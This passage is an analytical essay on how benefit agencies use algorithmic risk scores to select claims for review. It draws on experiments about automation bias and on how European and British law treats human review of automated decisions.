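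The department is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It began another less than three months later, apologised, and restarted it in March 2026. That review ended on 20 May, and the department opened another on 12 November. Jane says that when she rang to complain, a member of staff told her she was getting "free money" and asked what she was moaning about. A week after her new complaint, the examiner upheld an earlier one because the department had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. The department then told her she would face no more reviews.

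Her account doesn't show whether the department selected her by a rule or at random, but in either case a better risk model would not have solved the problem. The department knew the date of her last review and what her doctor had written. A simple check of both before it sent the message would have stopped at least two of the reviews.

### A new model for choosing reviews

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In its reply of 22 October, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures.

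Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model on live claims to help choose which ones to review. Staff would still make every decision. The model may be one that the National Audit Office said in 2025 was being developed to help the department find and correct fraud and error in existing claims.

The answer is compatible with the test when read closely. An advance is a request for early payment, not a claim, and a Targeted Case Review becomes a fraud investigation only if a reviewer suspects fraud and refers it. The word "directly" covers both cases. But the answer would have misled most readers about how the department uses these models, and it left out the referral and refusal figures for advances, which the department had published 15 months earlier.

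The distinction will also make little difference to a claimant the new model selects. She will get the same request for bank statements, the same two weeks to answer and the same threat of suspension as anyone under suspicion. If her reviewer knows that a model chose her, that knowledge could bias the review, a risk the advances team has tried to remove. The department already includes some random claims in its Targeted Case Reviews, so it could easily extend the safeguard by not telling reviewers which claims were chosen at random.

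## Experiments on why people follow a computer's wrong advice

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides its risk scores from reviewers because a high score might lead them to expect fraud. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later among civil servants, police officers and child-protection staff. Participants in the cockpits deferred strongly to the computer, much more than most of the public officials did, but the two groups had very different tasks.

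### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flying task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

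The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directives on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong directives, although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted them. In her account for NASA, Skitka reports that only one student followed none of the wrong directives and nearly a quarter followed all six.

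The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, it raised accuracy from about 82% to 94%. On the 12 others, accuracy was about 99% without the aid and 47% with it. If students had gone on behaving the same way, an aid that was wrong more than about one time in five would have made them worse overall. (This threshold is rough, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it.)

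The result for missed events is more informative than the result for wrong directives, because both groups faced the same six events. Only students with the aid received wrong directives, so that result has no comparison group. Those students might have obeyed a mistaken human co-pilot just as often.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone did not justify doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. If caseworkers do the same, a note in a claimant's file that someone checked the evidence may be wrong even if its writer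 believed it.

### Effort, trust and blame

One explanation is that checking takes effort, so people skip it when a computer offers an answer. Skitka tested this indirectly by removing the effort. Participants read scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. Each scenario gave a computer's recommendation, the reading from ordinary gauges, and the reliability of each source (99%, 80% or 50%). When the two sources recommended different actions, people chose the more reliable one, and they did not systematically prefer the computer in any of the scenarios.

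The students in the cockpit had therefore probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and believing the aid instead. This is the weak form of automation bias, also seen in the caseworker who never opens the file.

A second explanation is that people come to trust a system that is usually right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which people followed a system more often when it was more accurate. But trust cannot fully explain the cockpit results. The students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, below the actual 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

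Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors. (Skitka draws the opposite conclusion, apparently by misreading the sign of the correlation.) Distrusting the aid may have helped them avoid errors, or they may have checked the gauges more often, which would have prevented errors and revealed more of the aid's mistakes.

Divided attention is a third possible explanation. Every student in the cockpit experiment had to keep tracking the target, with or without the aid, so the experiment did not test whether a lighter workload would have helped. But other experiments that De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite link time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against blaming every missed problem on complacency. They argue that how people use a computer's help also depends on the case, the user's skill and the design of the tool.

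People may also feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine. In the cockpit experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, and the link was stronger for following wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) than for missing events (0.44). But the experimenters asked about responsibility afterwards, so the students may have been explaining their behaviour rather than reporting its cause.

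The last explanation is that clearing a guilty claimant can have worse consequences for a caseworker than pursuing an innocent one. The nearest test is in Skitka's car and nuclear scenarios, where one source advised action and the other advised doing nothing. When a mistake could expose the surrounding community to radioactivity, people leaned towards shutting down the reactor even if the warning came from the less reliable source, and whether that source was the computer or the gauges. A caseworker who stops a payment to be on the safe side may therefore not be deferring to the computer, and might have done the same after an anonymous tip. These scenarios concerned physical danger, so they do not show how strongly the fear of blame for a missed fraud affects a caseworker.

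### Is a computer more persuasive than a person?

The cockpit experiment did not compare wrong advice from a computer with the same advice from a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that made this comparison.

Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

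| Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go, score from an algorithm | Same choice, score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About nine in ten citizens overrode the score, and whether the score came from a computer made no significant difference. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts.

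The participants took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap narrowed to 6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scandal therefore seems a better explanation than a lasting distrust of computers.

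These results are good evidence that people do not automatically accept a computer's score over contrary evidence they have just read. But the written evaluation was next to the score in the same table, and Skitka had already found no bias in scenarios with those conditions. A caseworker usually has to find the contrary evidence first, by opening a file or calling an employer, and the Dutch experiments could not show whether people would make that effort.

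### Advice that fits a suspicion

Selective adherence means following a computer's advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, such as a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second experiment by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for half the participants. Participants of Dutch descent let her go 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when she had a Dutch one.

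This result is fragile. A gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or 8% counting gaps in either direction. Among participants who had shown that they read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5% against 7%.

Most of the gap also came from the group with human advice, where the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% in the group with algorithmic advice. The difference between these two gaps may be due to chance, but the experiment gives little direct support for the idea that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

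Civil servants did the reverse and were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. But they acknowledge that officials answering a survey from a panel linked to the government may have wanted to appear fair.

Evidence from real decisions is more worrying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky courts in which judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. Even an accurate score does not protect people equally if officials accept it more readily for some groups than for others.

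Police officers also trust advice more when it agrees with their own judgment. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, asked 124 Dutch officers to choose between two places to intercept a fleeing offender, after a mock AI system recommended one of them. In one scenario, thieves had robbed a cash machine, and officers knew from experience that such thieves usually escape by motorway. When the system gave no explanation, officers rated their trust at 5.3 out of 7 for advice that fitted their professional judgment and 4.7 for advice that did not. They were more likely to follow advice they trusted more.

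Trusting advice because it matches one's own judgment can be quite reasonable. If an officer's experience and the computer's data are independent, agreement between them makes the advice more likely to be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence in a fraud check if a caseworker suspects foreign claimants and the model has learned from the decisions of caseworkers with the same suspicion, because both then repeat the same error. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct a system's errors that match their own prejudices.

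### Small effects on many decisions

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

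The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. One group decided without advice, another got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The experimenters told the professionals which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

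Participants followed the two models equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning they were reluctant to follow a computer's advice even when it would improve their decisions.

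Yet the advice changed who was chosen. Participants who decided alone favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair model, and participants with the generic model favoured men. Advice can therefore have a weak effect on each decision and still shift the outcome for a whole group. An agency that reviews thousands of claims should not take frequent disagreement between staff and the computer as proof that the computer has no influence.

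The paper also concludes that participants followed the generic model more often when it matched their preferences, but the paper's figures do not clearly support this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with no model.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the researchers found that people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. A caseworker whose managers care mainly about savings may feel the same pressure, whether or not she trusts the computer.

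### A faulty risk score in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study wrong scores in real cases. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records from welfare, health and criminal justice agencies. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, it marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

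The fault fed wrong values into some of the calculations, often zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The errors were usually small, but some moved a report across the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The county's later decisions supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

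Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, the error that matters most for a falsely accused claimant. Below the highest range, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory. The rate was still 57% for reports that should not have had that mark, so workers noticed something was wrong in only some of these cases.

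Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons that the score did not cover. The supervisor rule may also have raised the figure, since sending an investigator was easier than asking permission not to. The 57% therefore cannot be read as a rate of automation bias.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues offer several reasons why workers resisted the faulty scores as often as they did. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse, but the study could not test this.

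A more recent field experiment also suggests that child-protection staff can use a score without obeying it. *Better Together?* (2025) compares workers who could see an algorithm's scores with workers who could not. Workers did not investigate some children with the highest score, 20. When workers could not see the scores, these uninvestigated children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When workers could see the scores, the figure was 0.1, so they were better at recognising which of the highest-scoring children were in danger. The experiment found no significant expected benefit from following the scores more closely than workers already did.

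### Advice from chatbots

Chatbots give advice in fluent sentences, which may persuade people more than a number does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested health workers on clear-cut questions and found that they could only partly tell a chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. They followed 84.7% of the correct answers but still followed 58.7% of the wrong ones.

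Health workers followed 90% of the chatbot's wrong answers when it appeared as a friend, but 9.1% when it appeared to come from the health department. They followed 90.5% of the health department version's correct answers. This fits poorly with the theory that people defer to computers as authority figures, since workers were more discerning when the chatbot looked official. The estimates are imprecise, though. Across all versions, the odds that workers would follow an answer were about four times as high if it was correct, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.

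*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food assistance in the United States, describes a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. Answering a question about the rules is a much narrower task than deciding whether a claimant lied, and a caseworker can usually check the answer against the rulebook.

### Which remedies have worked

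Telling people to check a computer's advice is not enough to stop them from following it when it is wrong. In another of Skitka's cockpit experiments, students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of training. Those told they *could* check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59.

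Training about the bias helped, but the students who received it still followed more than two in five wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as the other students. Amsterdam's training for its Smart Check staff had some experimental support, but an agency could not rely on such training alone.

Displaying the word "Verify" beside every directive had no effect. Adding a second student to watch the screen had no effect either, although that student also had to do multiplication problems. Asking a busy colleague to countersign an agency's decisions may help just as little.

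Experiments on accountability have given mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way. De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite another experiment in which accountability reduced automation bias. What people are accountable for probably matters too, since a caseworker who answers only for missed fraud has a reason to agree with every flag.

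Explaining a computer's advice has done little to help people judge it. In the Dutch police experiment, some officers received a short reason for the recommendation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. This had no significant effect on their trust, whether or not the advice matched their own judgment. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people used a poor algorithm over several rounds and were told how it worked. They did not learn to disregard its bad advice. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment with a similar result, in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

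Explanations might sometimes do harm. Allegheny County's tool showed workers a score but not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest that listing those facts might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records. A benefits caseworker who reads "undeclared wages in April" next to a flag could make the same mistake, taking the computer's summary as evidence that somebody had checked.

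A more promising approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Researchers call methods that do this cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment listed as related work in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), found that they can reduce over-reliance on AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order when comparing people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0%, and the other at 3.9%. These rates are far below the 65% in the cockpit, but the tasks were so different that the order of the steps may explain only part of the gap.

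People who decide first may become committed to their answer and reject correct advice, which in a fraud check means missing a wrong claim. Neither deciding first nor hiding the score protects against a caseworker's own prejudices.

### From experiments to caseworkers with quotas

People deferred most to the computer when they had to look for contrary evidence while doing something else, and when failing to act seemed dangerous. They deferred least when the evidence was in front of them, or when they were experienced staff who had their own sources of information and were free to disagree.

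*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine earlier studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who earned money by finishing tasks quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

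Expertise may not protect professional caseworkers from automation bias. The pilots were experts doing their own job, and nearly all of them acted on a false alarm. A quota can also give a caseworker much the same incentives as an online worker. If managers judge her by how many cases she closes in a day, she gains by agreeing with the flag and loses by spending half an hour trying to reach an employer.

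The type of question may also matter, but researchers disagree about how. De-Arteaga and her colleagues associate automation bias with diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, and algorithm aversion with forecasts of what people will do. According to the survey, forecasts may instead increase automation bias because they are harder. Fraud checks involve both kinds of question, since a data match concerns a fact and a risk score gives only a probability.

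Vignette studies, in which people judge short written cases, probably underestimate how much officials in a benefits office defer to a computer. Participants are shown the contrary evidence, have time to read it, and have no backlog of other cases. They are also new to the computer, so they have not had months to get used to accepting its advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves say that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

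Experience could also make people rely on an algorithm less. According to research that De-Arteaga and her colleagues cite, this happens after people repeatedly see it make the same mistake. A caseworker who learned that three in four flags were wrong might well become sceptical. But she learns this only if someone tells her the outcomes or if wrongly accused claimants challenge her decisions, and in the Netherlands few parents objected.

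None of these experiments asked benefit caseworkers to decide on real fraud flags, and Selten and colleagues call for tests on welfare workers. The closest evidence is from Allegheny County, where staff made real decisions about families and had good records to consult. They still investigated more than half of the families the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. A caseworker with less information and a daily target would probably correct fewer false flags.

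## What the law requires of the human reviewer

A caseworker who approves a flag without looking at any other evidence may not be breaking any law. Criminal courts presume a defendant innocent, but benefit agencies mostly work under administrative law, where claimants often have to prove they are entitled to the money. Europe's strictest rules on automated decisions apply only when no person plays a real part in the decision.

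### Why the presumption of innocence rarely helps

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives the presumption of innocence to people charged with a criminal offence. A claimant who loses a benefit has usually not been charged with anything. The agency has decided that she does not meet the conditions for a payment, and it normally needs to find only that this is more likely than not.

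It is reasonable to make claimants prove some things, because they know where they live and what they earn, and an agency that had to establish every fact itself would pay very slowly. The case is much weaker when the agency already holds the evidence. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated a benefit claim as a joint inquiry in which claimants supply what they can reasonably be expected to know and the department looks up what it can find more easily than they can. By that standard, HMRC should probably have checked payroll records before it asked parents to prove that they lived in Britain.

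An applicant has to prove that she qualifies for a benefit, but an agency that wants money back normally has to prove that the debt exists. That principle defeated Robodebt in *Amato*, and it applies whether or not a decision is automated. Agencies suspend payments before either side has proved anything, so a claimant can lose her income when the agency needs the least evidence.

A penalty that national law treats as administrative can still count as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights considers how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. In *Jussila v Finland* (2006), it treated a 10% tax surcharge as criminal under Article 6, although Finnish law did not, because the surcharge was meant to deter and punish. Australia's 10% "recovery fee" and Michigan's fourfold penalty might well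 have met the same test, though the convention binds neither place. Even in criminal cases, the court lets governments presume some facts, within reasonable limits, if the accused has a real chance to rebut them.

The Dutch all-or-nothing debts are harder to classify. Officials treated them as recovery, but a parent who had underpaid by €80 could owe €11,520. A lawyer could argue that most of that sum was punishment.

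### When an official's approval does not count

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit or demanding repayment has such effects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court read the article as a ban that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. Governments can pass laws that allow exceptions, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as one possible purpose. Such a law must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the decision. A national parliament in Europe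 could therefore legalise fully automated benefit decisions, but only with those safeguards.

The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" at the end. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument in a case about a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked what lay behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

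The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself the automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because SCHUFA had calculated it.

An official who approves a flag without other evidence is in much the same position as the bank's employee. If the agency's staff nearly always do this, the flag is arguably the decision, and the agency needs a law that authorises it. A flag that strongly influences only some cases probably does not count as the decision. Dutch reviewers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare reviews that the risk model prompted, so the score did not determine the result. HMRC, by contrast, suspended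 payments to all 23,794 people whose travel matches it investigated in the first rollout. Those suspensions fit the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling much better than the Dutch reviews do, although the ruling came after Brexit and so does not bind British courts.

How the ruling applies inside a single agency is less certain. The CJEU was worried about a gap between two organisations, and an agency that both calculates and uses a score has all the information needed to explain it. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM en het Handvest*, reads the ruling more broadly and focuses on how the score affects the actions of whoever receives it. That seems the better reading, since a claimant is no better protected when the same agency calculates and uses the score.

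### Is being picked for a check a decision?

Dutch lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 also covers the earlier step of choosing whom to check. In March 2024 the government's lawyers advised that using a profile to select someone for an extra check was probably a banned automated decision. As Çapkurt explains, no Dutch law specifically authorised such profiling, so the advice implied that all of the agencies' risk selection was unlawful.

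The Dutch data protection authority was more permissive. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) states that a light, routine check does not normally affect someone significantly, even if it makes mistakes more likely to come to light. Agencies can select people by risk without a special law if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination in advance.
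- They keep checking for discrimination afterwards.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
- It does not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the agency stores or shares the result for other uses.
- The person can find out about the selection.

The cabinet adopted this position in December 2024. Under the third condition, which matters most for the reviewer, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens requires the official to know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. If a computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, and the official does not know exactly how it chose those people, the authority considers the decision fully automated and unlawful without specific legislation.

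Çapkurt objects that Article 22 does not require the official to know anything in particular about the algorithm. On this view, the article's main purpose is to stop an agency from acting on the score alone. Article 22 probably covers even the decision to investigate someone, if only the score determines that decision.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results. An official who has studied the model thoroughly may still approve everything it flags, while one who knows nothing about it may telephone the employer about the April wages. The first official more easily meets the authority's knowledge requirement, but the second does far more for the claimant. Britain's reviewers of Universal Credit advances would also have trouble meeting that requirement, because they never see the score.

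The authority's advice also sets a more useful standard, which is that a reviewer should check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of the person selected. Amsterdam's Smart Check came close to meeting it. The model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, and staff then worked through six questions, including whether the three most influential facts clearly pointed to an irregularity. Çapkurt thinks the process was probably outside the ban, because staff could disagree with the score.

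Agencies have been slow to apply these rules to their existing tools. In August 2025, 20 months after the SCHUFA ruling, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax administration to produce a plan for testing its selection tools against the rules (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

### The right to an explanation

People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

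The court ruled that the company behind such an assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain any difference between the result it calculated and the one it gave her.

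This kind of explanation would be very useful to the woman whose former employer kept reporting her wages. The agency would have to tell her that it had used a payroll return for April and that she would not have been flagged without it, so she would know whom to ask for a correction. A claimant in Rotterdam would gain less. If the city told her that she would have scored lower as a man or with better Dutch, she would have grounds to complain of discrimination but no record to correct.

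The right has a serious weakness: it applies only if the decision was automated. If an official approved the flag, the agency can say that a person decided. The claimant then has to show that the official merely followed the computer, but the agency holds the evidence. Çapkurt points out that the CJEU could apply Article 22 to SCHUFA because it knew how often banks followed the score, but a claimant rarely has such figures.

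Agencies may also be able to give vaguer explanations if details would help fraudsters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts this where a law allows it, but knew of no Dutch law that did. The authority says an agency should normally tell people why it selected them by the time it announces its final decision.

### SyRI and the check nobody could inspect

A court ruled against SyRI, the Dutch government's data-linking system, even though people checked its results. Public bodies could use SyRI to combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits. A risk model gave points for suspicious combinations and flagged people who scored above a cut-off. Analysts then looked for false positives before the minister sent out "risk reports" naming people worth investigating. The agencies could not impose a penalty based on a report alone.

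Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the SyRI system. The Hague District Court accepted that the cost of fraud justified action and that agencies could lawfully use risk profiles in some circumstances, but found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

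The judges objected mainly to the secrecy. The government refused to reveal the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not verify its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or check whether the indicators were valid. They also could not rule out discrimination, which was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Nobody had to tell people they were the subject of a risk report, so they could hardly defend themselves against one.

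The analysts' review did not solve this, because the public could not find out how they made the final selection. An official who approves a flag without other evidence would probably do even less to convince a court that the process was fair.

The Hague District Court found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. The government could keep the report for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. This threshold for a significant effect is lower than one that counts only financial loss. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR or the right to a fair trial.

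Under the ruling, the SyRI provisions no longer had legal force for the organisations that had sued and the people they represented, and the government did not appeal. The ruling's wider effect was limited because the judges refused to order the government to publish its risk models or delete all the data, and left in place the broader law that lets the same agencies share information.

Privacy arguments can nevertheless help individual claimants. According to Çapkurt, Dutch courts usually exclude evidence that an agency obtained by violating a fundamental right, but they do not automatically exclude it if the agency broke only the GDPR. A claimant who faces a debt after an unlawful home visit may therefore do better to rely on the right to private life than on Article 22 of the GDPR.

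### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* reports that most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

The new wording makes clear that a token approval does not count as meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test must also consider how much the decision relied on profiling. But the Act does not specify how much an official has to do, and ministers can make regulations on whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of cases.

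The officials who suspended child benefit in 2025, before the new test applied, could not see anything that would have cleared a family returning by ferry. If meaningful involvement requires the information and authority to reach a different result, their approval would probably fail the test. A reviewer of Universal Credit advances who reads the file and can approve the payment would probably pass, even without seeing the score. But the department holds the money before that reviewer looks at the request, so a claimant could argue that the hold is a separate automated decision. The hold usually lasts about a day, which would make it harder to show a significant effect.

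Failing the British test has milder consequences than failing the European one. The National Law Review reports that the Act gives organisations more legal grounds for fully automated decisions, while keeping stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. For other decisions, an agency has to inform people and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. It can do all of this after it has stopped their payments. An agency could therefore admit that its officials add nothing to the decision and still comply with these provisions, as long as it offers a proper review afterwards.

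### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and agencies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the tools as well as the decisions. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's list of high-risk uses exempts fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring but not from the entry on benefits. A system that does only preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. An agency might argue that choosing claims for review is preparatory, but the exception would still not cover a typical risk score, because it involves profiling.

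Article 14, on human oversight, defines automation bias as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mainly governs providers, the organisations that develop a system. Agencies that use one have separate duties, mostly in Article 26.

| | Provider | Agency using the system |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign competent, trained staff with enough authority and support |
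| Automation bias | Enable those staff to remain aware of it | No separate duty, but training and support are required |
| Disagreement | Make it possible to disregard or override the output | Give staff the authority to do so |
| Data | Examine training data for possible bias | Use relevant and representative input data, where the agency controls it |
| Claimants | No direct duty under Article 14 | Tell them about the system and assess its effects on fundamental rights |

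An agency that develops its own model has both sets of duties. Rotterdam would have been in this position after it took over development from Accenture.

These duties would make it harder for an agency to give staff an unexplained score that they have no power to reject. They do not specifically require an official to find a second source before approving a flag, or an agency to keep paying benefits in the meantime. Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. An agency could therefore meet its training duty while its officials approve flags without other evidence, although a quota that left them no time to check might breach its duty to provide support.

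None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, which DLA Piper describes as including access to essential services. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that introduces a risk model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before it must comply.

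The European Union also weakened a general duty to train staff. Agencies previously had to ensure their employees' understanding of AI, but now they have to take measures to support it. Another change could help claimants by letting agencies process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Swedish auditors had found agencies unsure which personal data they could use for such work.

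### The data matches that both laws can miss

The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover a simple data match, such as a comparison of reported wages with payroll returns, but it might cover a matching tool that learned from examples how to link records.

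The GDPR has no such limit, since Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind. The following results would have been likely if the earlier systems had all operated under both European laws, with the high-risk duties in force.

| System | Article 22 of the GDPR | High-risk duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Banned unless a law with safeguards allowed them | Probably outside, because people wrote the rules |
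| Robodebt's automatic debts | Banned unless a law with safeguards allowed them | Probably outside, because the calculation was fixed |
| The Dutch childcare risk model | Disputed, because staff made the final decisions | Inside |
| HMRC's travel match | Depends on whether the official's approval counted | Probably outside, if it only compared records |

HMRC's match is the most likely to fall outside both laws, because it used simple data and an official approved each suspension. Yet it led HMRC to stop payments to about 14,400 eligible people.

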